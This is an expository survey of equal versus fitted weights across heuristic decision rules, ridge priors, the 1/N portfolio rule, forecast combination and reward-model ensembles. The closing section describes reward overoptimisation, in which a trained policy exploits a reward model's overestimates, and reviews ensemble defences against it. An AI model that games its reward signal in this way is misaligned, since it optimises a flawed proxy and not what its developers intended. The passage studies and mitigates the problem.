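A learning curve plots a method's accuracy on new cases against the amount of training data. The curves for two methods can cross, so a comparison at one sample size may not hold at another. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed the house-price data, one of the 20 sets. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training cases but worse after 100.

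Such a curve is meaningful only if the methods are tested on new cases. Chater and colleagues (2003) used German city populations to compare take-the-best with a neural network and other flexible methods. They found that take-the-best was competitive until the training set exceeded about 40% of the cities, and then fell behind. But they tested every method on all the cities, including those used for training, which favours methods that memorise. When Brighton (2006) tested only on new cities, take-the-best stayed ahead at every sample size.

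Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples*, drew learning curves for 63 data sets with 13 to 601 objects. They kept numerical cues as they were and used each object in only one training pair. Pairs that share an object contain overlapping information. In the homelessness study, 25 training cities form 300 pairs, but these contain much less information than 300 pairs with no cities in common.

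Tallying was generally the most accurate method at the start of the curves. When Şimşek and Buckmann trained the methods on half of the objects in each data set, using all possible pairs, tallying came last:

| Method | Average accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Decision tree | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Single best cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

With this much data, using one well-chosen cue worked better than counting all of them. The ranking may have changed from 1999 partly because the cues were numerical, and splitting a numerical cue at the median discards detail that a regression could use. The average curves cannot show exactly where regression and tallying cross, because only 34 of the data sets were large enough to supply 20 separate training pairs, and only 11 to supply 100.

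Tallying improves quickly because it only has to learn each cue's direction. Suppose a cue is right in 70% of the pairs on which it favours one object. By Şimşek and Buckmann's formula, one training pair on which the cue favours an object gives a 70% chance of learning its direction correctly, and five give 84%. The cue's expected accuracy on a new pair is then 58% after one training pair and 63% after five, and it can never exceed 70%. Further pairs add little to tallying, while a regression can keep using them to improve its weights.

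### Tallying as an infinitely strong prior

Parpart and colleagues asked whether tallying does well because it ignores information or because equal weights are a good first guess. They built a family of models with ordinary regression at one end and tallying at the other. The starting point is ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖².

Each row of X describes one pair of objects, with +1 for a cue that favours the left-hand object, −1 for one that favours the right-hand object and 0 for a tie. The vector y uses the same coding to show which object had the higher outcome. The first part of the formula is the squared prediction error, and the second is a penalty on large weights. When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression.

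Ridge regression is also a form of Bayesian inference. It combines the data with a prior, a distribution that describes what someone believes about the weights before seeing the data. The prior for each weight is normal with mean zero and standard deviation η. The penalty is θ = σ²/η², where σ² is the variance of the noise, so a narrower prior means a heavier penalty.

Their "half-ridge" model assumes that the signs of the weights are known and removes the half of each prior that has the wrong sign. As η approaches zero, the prior confines the weights to a region so small that all the weights in it fit the data almost equally well. The estimates then depend on the prior alone, which treats every cue alike. The average of each weight approaches η√(2/π), or about 0.8η. The weights shrink toward zero, but their ratios approach 1. The model's choices depend only on these ratios, so in the limit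 it is equivalent to tallying with known signs.

Suppose two uncorrelated cues get regression weights of 0.6 and 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.1, and both true weights are known to be positive. Half-ridge estimates move towards equality as the prior narrows:

| Standard deviation of the prior (η) | First weight divided by second |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 1.02 |

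Ordinary ridge regression would keep the ratio at 3 throughout, because it shrinks both weights by the same proportion. The half-ridge model moves the ratio towards 1 because it also uses the weights' known signs.

Parpart and colleagues ran the half-ridge model on the 20 data sets with training sets of several sizes. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in every data set and at every size. Regression with the correct signs also outperformed tallying, a comparison missing from Dawes's table. When the methods had to learn the signs from the training data, Parpart and colleagues again found cases in which the simple rules beat regression. Much of tallying's original advantage may therefore have come from regression getting signs wrong. Tallying also learned its signs from the sample, but it set each cue's sign separately, while overlap between cues can push a regression weight below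 zero.

A second model handles cues whose signs are unknown. It predicts one copy of the outcome for each cue and penalises only the weights that link a copy to the other cues. With no penalty, every copy gets the ordinary regression weights. With an infinite penalty, each cue predicts only its own copy, so its weight reflects its validity regardless of its overlap with other cues. Counting the signs of the resulting predictions gives tallying, and following the largest prediction gives take-the-best. Intermediate penalties again did best in all 20 data sets.

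The best model on a continuum always does at least as well as the models at its two ends, so the informative result is that the best model was never at either end. Parpart and colleagues also identified the best prior by its accuracy on the test pairs. Someone using the method would have to choose the prior's strength from the training data and would sometimes choose badly.

### What remains of "less is more"

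Gigerenzer and Brighton use the term "less-is-more effect" for cases where more information or computation lowers accuracy even though it is free. Parpart and colleagues accept that tallying can beat ordinary regression, but deny that ignoring information is ever the best option. They say tallying does well because it applies a strong prior that happens to be roughly true. Keeping part of that prior while giving the data some influence does better still.

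In both accounts, unrestricted weights vary too much in small samples. The accounts differ on whether to replace those weights with a fixed rule or restrain them. Results on the 20 data sets favour restraint, but Bayesian theory guarantees that extra information helps on average only if the prior is correct, and a prior that is narrow and wrong can do worse than a simple rule.

Half-ridge models also give equal expected weights before any data are observed, if the prior is the same for every cue and the signs are known. Observations then move the weights apart, faster if the prior is wider.

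### The regressions had no penalty

A statistician could object that Czerlinski and colleagues compared tallying with a weak baseline. Their multiple regression was ordinary least squares, with no penalty to stop it from fitting noise. With six cues and 25 training cities, a careful analyst would probably have used ridge regression or something similar. Tallying's one-point win over unpenalised regression is little evidence of how it would compare with a penalised one. Gigerenzer and colleagues also report that a more complex method, a Bayesian network that estimated the dependencies between cues, predicted up to three points better than take-the-best on average over the same 20 problems.

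Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020) ran a more direct test in *Robust priors for regularized regression*. They trained penalised logistic regressions on 50 pairs from each of the 20 data sets, repeating this over 1,000 random splits. Standard ridge regression performed well overall, which supports the objection, but its accuracy fell when the penalty was heavy. They then changed the penalty to pull the weights toward the tallying solution instead of zero. This version first learns the sign of each cue and a single size for all the weights, which gives the tallying solution w₀. It then penalises distance from w₀, replacing θ‖w‖² with θ‖w − w₀‖².

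The new version predicted well at every penalty strength, because even an extreme penalty only reduces it to tallying. Take-the-best also worked as a target. Regression weights shuffled among the cues did not, so the benefit depends on the target being sensible, not just non-zero. With a sensible target, choosing the strength of the prior is also easier, because a bad choice harms predictions less.

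*Simple Regression Models* (2017) compares simple methods with state-of-the-art regression on 60 real data sets. Equal-weights regression and other simple models "routinely outperformed" the state-of-the-art methods, especially when training sets were small. The early results were therefore not just a product of unpenalised regression. Nelson, by contrast, would give up ordinary regression only when researchers have strong prior knowledge of how the model's parameters are related.

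No simple model in the 60-set comparison predicted well on every data set, but nearly every data set had at least one simple model that predicted it well. Someone with a new data set would still have to find out which model that is, and a small sample leaves few cases for that test.

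## The 1/N rule against optimised portfolios

Investors also choose between equal and fitted weights. An investor with N assets can follow the 1/N rule and put 1/N of the money into each, or use past returns to estimate which mix will do best. The asset returns correspond to the reward terms, and their weighted sum is the portfolio's return.

Markowitz (1952) derived the best mix for an investor who cares only about the mean and variance of the portfolio's return. The investor chooses the weights x, the shares of wealth placed in each asset, to maximise

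xᵀμ − (γ/2) xᵀΣx,

where μ lists the assets' expected returns above the safe interest rate, Σ is the covariance matrix of their returns, and γ measures the investor's dislike of risk. The solution is x = (1/γ)Σ⁻¹μ. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives shares that add up to 100% and no longer depend on γ. Regression weights have the same form, with the predictors' covariances with the outcome in place of μ, so overlap between assets causes the same trouble as overlap between predictors.

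For two assets with equal volatility (standard deviation of return) and correlation ρ, the weights are proportional to μ₁ − ρμ₂ and μ₂ − ρμ₁. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, a draft of their later article, give an example in which both assets have an expected return of 8%, a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. The best split is 50:50. If the investor estimates 9% for the first asset, the weights are proportional to 0.0108 and −0.0091, which add up to only 0.0017. The formula therefore puts 635% of the investor's wealth into the first asset and −535% into the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it. The same error does far less damage when the assets overlap less:

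| Correlation | Weight on first asset | Weight on second asset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 106% | −6% |
| 0.99 | 635% | −535% |

An error of one percentage point is ordinary. With a correlation of 0.99, the yearly difference between the two returns has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so an estimate of the average difference from ten years of data has a standard error of 0.9 points. The portfolio based on the mistaken estimate still has an expected return of 8%, but its volatility is 26%, compared with 20% for the equal split.

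### Fourteen models on seven data sets

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 models of portfolio choice against the 1/N rule on seven sets of monthly returns. The assets include American sectors and industries, national stock indexes, and portfolios of shares sorted by company size and by the ratio of book value to market value. Each set has 3 to 24 assets.

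DeMiguel and colleagues tested each model with a rolling window. They estimated its weights from the previous 120 months, held the resulting portfolio for the next month, then moved the window forward by a month and repeated the process. They judged each model on three measures. The Sharpe ratio is the mean return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation. The certainty equivalent is the safe return that the investor would accept in place of the portfolio, calculated as the mean minus γ/2 times the variance. Turnover is the share of wealth traded each month.

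The simplest model puts the sample means and covariances straight into Markowitz's formula. Most of the others try to limit estimation error. Some shrink the expected returns towards a common value, and others ignore expected returns and minimise the variance. Several forbid negative weights, which also works as shrinkage because it has the same effect as raising the estimated return of any asset that the formula would otherwise sell short.

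None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of the three measures. The 2006 draft gives these monthly Sharpe ratios for the simplest model:

| Data set | 1/N | Optimised, same data | Optimised, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| National indexes | 0.13 | 0.21 | −0.07 |
| Size and book-to-market portfolios with four factors | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

The middle column exaggerates what was achievable, because the optimiser also fitted the noise in those months. Even so, optimisation appeared to double the Sharpe ratio on the sector data but actually cut it by more than half.

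Some models ranked above 1/N. In the draft, the best overall rank on the Sharpe ratio went to a portfolio that minimised variance without using expected returns and gave every asset at least half of its equal share, so its weights lay between fitted and equal weights. It beat 1/N on four of the six data sets reported, but only one of these differences was statistically significant. On the certainty equivalent, 1/N ranked first. Shrinking the expected returns towards a common value helped little on its own. It moved them between 31% and 66% of the way, and the weights remained extreme.

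On the industry data, the simplest model's weights ranged from −3,797,409% to 969,094%. Weights this extreme come from the last step of the calculation, which divides each weight by the sum of all the weights. If the unscaled weights are 3.00 and −2.99, dividing by their sum of 0.01 turns them into 30,000% and −29,900%. DeMiguel and colleagues report that their conclusions also held for portfolios that included the safe asset, which don't need this division, so it doesn't explain the whole result. Kirby and Ostdiek (2012) objected that DeMiguel and colleagues' test was built around portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover, and they proposed optimised rules that trade much less.

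### The critical estimation window

How much data would the simplest model need? DeMiguel and colleagues call the answer the critical estimation window, the smallest number of months M at which the fitted portfolio is expected to beat 1/N on the certainty equivalent. Write S* for the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and S_ew for that of the equally weighted one. If the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the N expected returns, estimation error costs N/(2γM) on average. The 1/N rule costs (S*² − S_ew²)/(2γ), provided that the investor puts the right total amount into the risky assets. Fitted weights win once

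M > N / (S*² − S_ew²).

The Sharpe ratio of any portfolio equals S* times the correlation c between its return and the best portfolio's. The denominator is therefore S*²(1 − c²). As with unit weights and regression, the required sample depends on how strong the signal is and how closely the equally weighted sum follows the best one.

For the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues set S* at 0.15 and S_ew at 0.12. With 25 assets, the critical window is 25/0.0081, or about 3,090 months. Their full formula also allows for errors in the covariances, which raises the figure only to about 3,240. Nearly all of the problem comes from the expected returns. Solving the full formula for different Sharpe ratios gives:

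| S* | S_ew | Months needed, 25 assets | Months needed, 50 assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 320 | 630 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 950 | 1,890 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | 3,240 | 6,470 |

The published article rounds the last row to about 3,000 and 6,000 months, while investors commonly use 120. The smaller figure is 250 years, or 120 months per asset, whereas Dawes's rule of thumb for regression was 15 to 20 observations per predictor. Monthly returns carry a much weaker signal than test scores do.

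The critical window depends heavily on how well equal weights already perform. In a simulated market driven by one common factor, the best Sharpe ratio was 0.1477. The 1/N rule reached 0.1356 with 10 assets, 0.1447 with 25 and 0.1466 with 50, and the critical windows were 3,022, 29,227 and 158,043 months respectively. DeMiguel and colleagues then raised asset-specific volatility from an average of 20% a year to 75%. The Sharpe ratio of 1/N with 10 assets fell to 0.0842, and the simplest model beat it with a window of 360 months.

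### Longer samples and better forecasts

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame poor inputs when optimised portfolios do badly. An investor who relies on a short rolling window might forecast that cash will beat shares just because it did in the past five years. They built more than 50,000 optimised portfolios from 13 data sets with 1,028 series, using three methods to avoid such forecasts. The first ignored expected returns and minimised variance. The second estimated a fixed premium for each asset from a long sample that ended before the test began, and the third used a sample that kept growing during the test. According to notes on the article by the blog Reasonable Deviations, some of the data went back to 1926, and the covariances came from windows of 5, 10 or 20 years.

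The optimised portfolios significantly outperformed 1/N on new data. Kritzman and colleagues conclude that optimising the covariances adds value even for an investor who cannot forecast returns. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) restated their case, again under the title *In Defense of Optimization*, but went too far in saying that preferring 1/N implies that all information about returns, risks and correlations is worthless. Information can be real and still too noisy to improve the weights. Five-year averages also cannot explain the whole disagreement, because DeMiguel and colleagues mainly used ten-year windows, and their minimum-variance portfolio, which used no expected returns, significantly beat 1/N on only one of six data sets.

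Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, find that an investor with modest forecasting ability gains substantially from mean-variance weights, and gains more as the number of assets rises. But DeMiguel and colleagues found that more assets favour 1/N. The formula is consistent with both results. In the simulated one-factor market, S* stays at 0.1477 however many assets there are, so each new asset only adds another expected return to estimate. But if a forecaster has separate information about each asset, S* rises with each one added. If S*² − S_ew² grows in proportion to N, N cancels out and the critical window stops growing.

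### The comparison on newer data

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test on six of the data sets with returns up to 2023, and deducted trading costs of 0.5% of the amount traded. With a 120-month window, the optimised rules significantly beat 1/N 19 times on the Sharpe ratio and 12 times on the certainty equivalent, compared with 5 and 2 times in the original study. (Their certainty-equivalent table has two more wins with p-values below 0.05 that they did not mark as significant.) No rule won on every data set and measure.

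Gelmini and Uberti made 72 comparisons on each measure at the 10% level, so about seven would be wins by chance if every rule were exactly as good as 1/N. The 19 wins are more than luck would explain, but 12 of them came from two data sets that share the same 20 portfolios of shares, so they are not 12 separate pieces of evidence.

The remaining comparisons don't show that the rules are equally good either. With the 372 months of industry data left for testing, the difference between two portfolios' Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 0.023 if their returns correlate at 0.9. An optimised rule would have to raise a typical 1/N ratio of 0.19 by about a fifth to be significantly better at the 5% level, and many investors would value a smaller gain.

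Gelmini and Uberti also let the window grow, so that each month's estimate used all the earlier data. This helped the simplest model on most of the data sets:

| Data set | 1/N | Optimised, 120-month window | Optimised, growing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| US industries | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| National indexes | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Market, size and value factors | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
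| Size and book-to-market, one factor | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Size and book-to-market, four factors | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

With growing windows, which never reached 500 months, the simplest model beat 1/N on four data sets, significantly on three. This supports Kritzman and colleagues' complaint about short samples. It needn't contradict the figure of 3,000 months, which assumes that 1/N already comes close to the best portfolio. For 11 assets with Sharpe ratios of 0.40 and 0.20, the full formula gives only about 145 months. Nobody could run the industry portfolio, however, because it traded 34 times the investor's wealth in an average month, which would cost 17% of that wealth each month at the stated rate.

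Gelmini and Uberti attribute the extra wins to the higher volatility of recent markets, but they did not separate two kinds of volatility that have opposite effects. In the simulation by DeMiguel and colleagues, only the volatility specific to each asset rose, which hurt 1/N and left the best Sharpe ratio unchanged. In a crisis like that of 2008, assets fall together. If all volatilities rise in proportion and expected returns stay the same, the Sharpe ratios of 1/N and the best portfolio both fall, the gap between their squares narrows, and 1/N becomes harder to beat.

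Equal risk contribution, a rule closely related to 1/N, beat it on the Sharpe ratio more often than any other rule did with the 120-month window. It chooses weights so that each asset contributes the same amount to the portfolio's variance. When all the correlations are equal, it weights each asset by one over its volatility, which amounts to equal weights on standardised returns. It significantly beat 1/N on three data sets, but the gains were small where the two portfolios were most alike, such as 0.231 against 0.221 for industries. On the three-factor data it did worse than 1/N. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) also argues for rules that use volatilities and ignore correlations, as a compromise between 1/N and full optimisation.

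### Six thousand random data sets

Most of the articles that claim to beat 1/N use a few familiar data sets. In *Sample selection bias, return moments, and the performance of optimal versus naive*, Li (2016) suspected that this choice of data explained their success. Li took 13 rules whose inventors had reported beating 1/N and first tested them on a standard set of 25 portfolios sorted by size and book-to-market ratio. All 13 had higher Sharpe ratios and certainty equivalents than 1/N. Li then formed 6,000 data sets at random from shares listed on the American exchanges. No rule significantly beat 1/N in more than 10% of these data sets, and most did significantly worse than 1/N on average.

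The 10% figure partly reflects how hard it is to reach significance in a single data set, but that doesn't explain the average losses. Sorted portfolios are also a favourable test for optimisers. Sorting shares by characteristics associated with returns spreads out the expected returns, and pooling many shares removes much of the noise. Li shows that the cost of using 1/N rises with the level and spread of expected returns and falls as volatilities rise. Doubling every expected return quadruples the cost, and doubling every volatility cuts it to a quarter. The cost can be high when correlations are very low, because a good optimiser can diversify better, and when they are very high, because small differences in return justify large differences in weight.

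Li used these relationships to predict whether a given rule or 1/N would do better on each data set, and switched between them accordingly. For all 13 rules, switching significantly outperformed both the original rule and 1/N.

*Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) illustrates the problem of short tests. It uses AI agents to select shares and statistical methods to weight them. The paper reports that 11 of its 15 combinations of method and objective beat 1/N from November 2023 to April 2024, and 10 of 15 did from October 2021 to April 2024. The shorter period is only six months, and the 15 combinations share the same market history. For a leading portfolio over the longer period, the p-value was 0.067 against an equally weighted S&P 500 and 0.062 against equal weights on the shares the agents selected. The second comparison is the better test of the weights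 because both portfolios hold the same shares.

### Mixing the two portfolios

Tu and Zhou (2011) proposed holding a mixture of 1/N and an optimised portfolio. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) summarises their result: the best mixture can outperform both of its ingredients. The reason is the trade-off between bias and variance. Let B be the expected loss from 1/N, which is all bias, and V the expected loss from the optimised portfolio. If the optimised weights are right on average, a mixture with a share δ in the optimised portfolio has an expected loss of

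(1 − δ)²B + δ²V.

This is smallest at δ = B/(B + V), where the loss is BV/(B + V), less than either B or V. With known covariances, B is proportional to S*² − S_ew² and V to N/M. For 25 assets and 120 months of data, the results are as follows, with all losses in units of 1/(2γ):

| S* and S_ew | Loss from 1/N | Loss from optimised | Best share in optimised | Loss from best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
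| 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.208 | 37% | 0.076 |
| 0.15 and 0.12 | 0.0081 | 0.208 | 4% | 0.0078 |

In the first case, mixing removes more than a third of the loss from 1/N. In the second, which uses the values for the American market, it removes about 4%, and any mixture with more than 7.5% in the optimised portfolio does worse than 1/N alone. The investor doesn't know B and has to estimate the best share from the same noisy returns, so the theoretical gain can easily disappear.

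Mixing 1/N with an optimised portfolio has had uneven results. In the draft by DeMiguel and colleagues, a mixture of 1/N and the minimum-variance portfolio had a higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N on four of six data sets, and the difference was significant on one. When Gelmini and Uberti tested the same mixture on newer data with a 120-month window, it did significantly better than 1/N on two data sets, but on another its Sharpe ratio was −0.33, compared with 0.19 for 1/N. The minimum-variance portfolio had done very badly on that data set, and the estimated mixture put too little into 1/N to make up for it.

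In later work, Kan, Wang and Zhou (2022) derive a combination for investors who have no safe asset. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) mixes mean-variance, minimum-variance and equal weights, but first works out how many of the available assets to include. Leaving assets out lowers V because there are fewer expected returns to estimate, but also loses whatever those assets would have added.

### Equal weights when the model is uncertain

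These calculations assume that the investor's statistical model is right and only its parameters are uncertain. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012) consider an investor who doubts the model itself. The investor starts from an estimated distribution of returns, considers every distribution within some distance of it, and picks the portfolio with the best worst-case outcome across those distributions. As the distance grows, the best portfolio approaches 1/N.

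A simplified version, with doubt only about the expected returns, shows why. Suppose the true expected returns can differ from the estimates μ̂ by any vector of length up to κ. The worst case for a portfolio w is an error that points directly against its weights, so the worst expected return is

wᵀμ̂ − κ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. When κ is large, the investor mainly wants to make ‖w‖ small, and among weights that add up to 100%, equal ones make it smallest. With estimated returns of 9% and 8%, and leaving volatility aside, the best portfolio puts these shares into the first asset:

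| Possible error in the estimates (κ) | Share in first asset |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 100% |
| 2 points | 69% |
| 5 points | 57% |
| 10 points | 54% |

The penalty κ‖w‖ resembles the ridge penalty on large weights, but because the shares must add up to 100%, it pulls them towards equality instead of zero. Justifying equal shares in the limit of extreme doubt requires no data on returns, but the investor must be equally unsure about every asset. If the possible error for the first asset is twice as large as for the second, the penalty becomes κ√(4w₁² + w₂²), and extreme doubt leads to 20% in the first asset and 80% in the second.

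## Averages of forecasts and of reward models

When reward terms measure different things, the right weights depend partly on what people value, but when every term estimates the same quantity, only accuracy matters. For example, a weighted average of two economists' forecasts of next year's inflation should come as close as possible to the true figure. The same goal applies when developers combine several reward models trained on the same preference votes, or several language models' judgments of the same pair of responses.

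### The best weights for two forecasts

Bates and Granger (1969) worked out the best weights for two forecasts that are each right on average. Let the forecast errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the error of the combined forecast has the variance

V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight with the smallest error variance:

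w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

This weight equals one half exactly when the two variances are equal, for any correlation below 1. If the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, the less accurate forecast gets a negative weight.

The Economics Network, a site for economics lecturers, gives an example with error variances of 2 and 12. The best weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the combined forecast has an error variance of 0.77. These figures imply a correlation of about −0.6, which is unusual, because forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. The table adds the results for other correlations:

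| Correlation | Best weight on first forecast | Error variance, best weights | Error variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 2.03 |
| 0 | 0.86 | 1.71 | 3.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.89 | 4.97 |

Equal weights do worse than the first forecast alone in every row, because the second forecast is so much less accurate. When the forecasts are closer in accuracy, equal weights do almost as well as the best weights. With variances of 2 and 2.4 and a correlation of 0.6, the best weight on the first forecast is 0.61, but equal weights give an error variance only 1.3% higher.

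The formula for V(w) can also be written as

V(w) = V(w*) + (w − w*)²D,

where D is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Equal weights therefore cost (½ − w*)²D. If the error in an estimated weight is unrelated to the new forecasts and averages zero, that weight costs D times its own variance. With T past forecasts to learn from, this comes to about V(w*)/T, so estimation pays once T exceeds V(w*) divided by the cost of equal weights. For variances of 2 and 2.4, that takes about 77 past forecasts. For variances of 2 and 3, it takes about 15.

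With more than two forecasts, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹**1**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors and **1** is a column of ones. The minimum-variance portfolio has the same formula. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, point out that equal weights are best whenever all rows of Σ have the same sum. This happens when all variances are equal and all correlations are equal, but also in many less regular cases.

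### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have often found that a plain average of forecasts predicts better than a combination with estimated weights. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used up to 73 predictors per country to forecast growth between 1959 and 1999. The forecasts from single predictors were unstable and on average did worse than a simple forecast from past growth. Combined forecasts often did better than that benchmark, and the most successful combinations, such as the mean, reacted least to each forecast's recent performance. Stock and Watson called the repeated success of simple combinations the "forecast combination puzzle".

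Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to estimation error in the weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that an estimated weight is often further from the best weight than the equal weight of one half is.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, treat the weight as random from the start and derive the loss in accuracy from estimating it. Estimation adds variance and can also introduce bias. If the weight on one forecast tends to be high when that forecast is too high, the combination will be too high on average, even though each forecast is right on average.

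They also simulated two forecasts of a series and estimated the weights from 30 observations, repeating this a million times for each setting. One method estimated the best weight, taking into account the correlation between the forecasts' errors. Another ignored the correlation and made each weight inversely proportional to the forecast's error variance. The table shows the error variance of each combination in four of the settings.

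| Error variances of the two forecasts | Equal weights | Ignoring correlation | Full estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 and 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| 1.96 and 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.44 | 1.46 |
| 2.78 and 1.69 | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 5.26 and 2.32 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

When the forecasts are equally accurate, estimating the full formula raises the error variance by about 4% compared with equal weights, close to the theoretical 1/T for one weight. The two methods perform equally well when one forecast's error variance is about 1.3 times the other's. In the last row, estimating the formula cuts the error variance by 16% compared with equal weights, but the result is only slightly better than using the better forecast alone.

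Weights that ignore the correlation lose almost nothing in the first row and keep most of the gain in the last. Bates and Granger had already suggested these weights, which resemble the correlation weights that Dana and Dawes tested. Smith and Wallis also recommend ignoring the covariances.

### How much there is to gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights are not much better than equal ones. Elliott and Liao therefore measured how much the best weights could improve accuracy. Estimating the weights of m forecasts from T observations raises the error variance by a fraction of at least about (m − 1)/T. With seven forecasts and 100 observations, the best weights have to reduce the variance by more than 6% compared with equal weights to be worth estimating.

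Elliott and Liao examined forecasts of American economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1968 to 2019. The forecasters' errors had similar variances and were positively correlated in every pair. They then formed every group of three forecasters who had forecast more than 40 of the same quarters, which gave 6,648 groups. On new data, the plain average beat the estimated weights in about half of the groups. Because the groups share forecasters and quarters, they provide far less evidence than 6,648 independent groups would.

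To see how large the gains could be more generally, Elliott and Liao drew correlation matrices at random, with equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative best weights. Equal weights did less than 5% worse than the best weights in the vast majority of cases. For seven forecasts, the gain from the best weights was too small to justify estimating them in about 90% of cases, even with 200 observations. The assumptions favour equal weights because they exclude forecasters who are more accurate than the rest, but they resemble the survey data.

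Under these assumptions, equal weights do worst when several forecasters are near-copies of one another. Suppose two forecasters make unrelated errors and six others all make nearly the same error. A plain average gives three quarters of the weight to what is almost a single forecast. The best response in this case is to drop the copies and average the other two. Elliott and Liao tested a method that looks for the subset whose average had the smallest past error. With eight forecasters and 100 past observations, the error variances on new data were:

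| Forecasters with unrelated errors | Near-copies | Plain average | Estimated weights | Average of chosen subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.74 | 1.61 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.21 |

Choosing a subset beats estimating every weight in all three rows, but when only one forecaster is redundant, it is better to keep everybody.

Pooling data can also make estimating weights worthwhile. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series in the M4 competition, which tested forecasting methods on 100,000 time series. The method that came second overall used fitted weights. It described each series by 42 features and learned from a large collection of series how to weight nine forecasting models. A single short series could not supply enough data to learn these weights.

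### Other explanations of the puzzle

Stock and Watson thought their results would be hard to explain in a stable environment. If the most accurate forecaster changes from decade to decade, weights fitted to a long history are out of date and weights fitted to a short one are noisy, so it can be safer to ignore past performance and weight the forecasters equally.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) emphasises errors in the forecasting models. When two combinations use the same models with different weights, the noise from fitting those models can obscure even large differences due to the weights. The paper also finds that estimating the weights adds no noise "at first-order" to the usual test of which combination is more accurate.

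This can be reconciled with Claeskens and colleagues. The accuracy lost to a wrong weight depends on the square of the weight's error, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/T, while the noise in a measured difference in accuracy usually shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. Estimation error therefore reduces accuracy in a small sample, but in a large one its effect can be too small for a test to detect. Some of the reported gains from plain averages may also be too small to matter. Smith and Wallis re-examined one of Stock and Watson's examples and concluded that the gain had no practical significance.

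### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble of reward models is a set of models trained on the same votes, for example from different random starting points. Designers usually have no reason to expect some members to be more accurate than others, or some pairs to have more similar errors. All the rows of Σ should then have about the same sum, which makes equal weights the best fixed weights and leaves little to gain from fitting them.

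Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between members. If each of k members has error variance σ² and the errors of each pair have correlation ρ, the average has error variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging five members reduces the variance by 16%, and no number of members can reduce it by more than 20%.

Training shifts a policy toward responses with high estimated rewards, including those that the reward model overrates. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes overoptimisation, in which the estimated reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. An average of several reward models' estimates can be accurate on ordinary responses and still be far too high on those the policy learns to produce.

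*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty of λ times the variance. Suppose three reward models score two responses, A and B, and the third model badly overrates B.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance (λ = 1) |
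|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The mean ranks B higher, so a policy trained on it would learn to exploit the third model's mistake. The other two rules rank A higher. Coste and colleagues argue that the minimum prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward. The variance penalty needs a suitable λ, since it would still rank B higher in this example if λ were below about 0.7.

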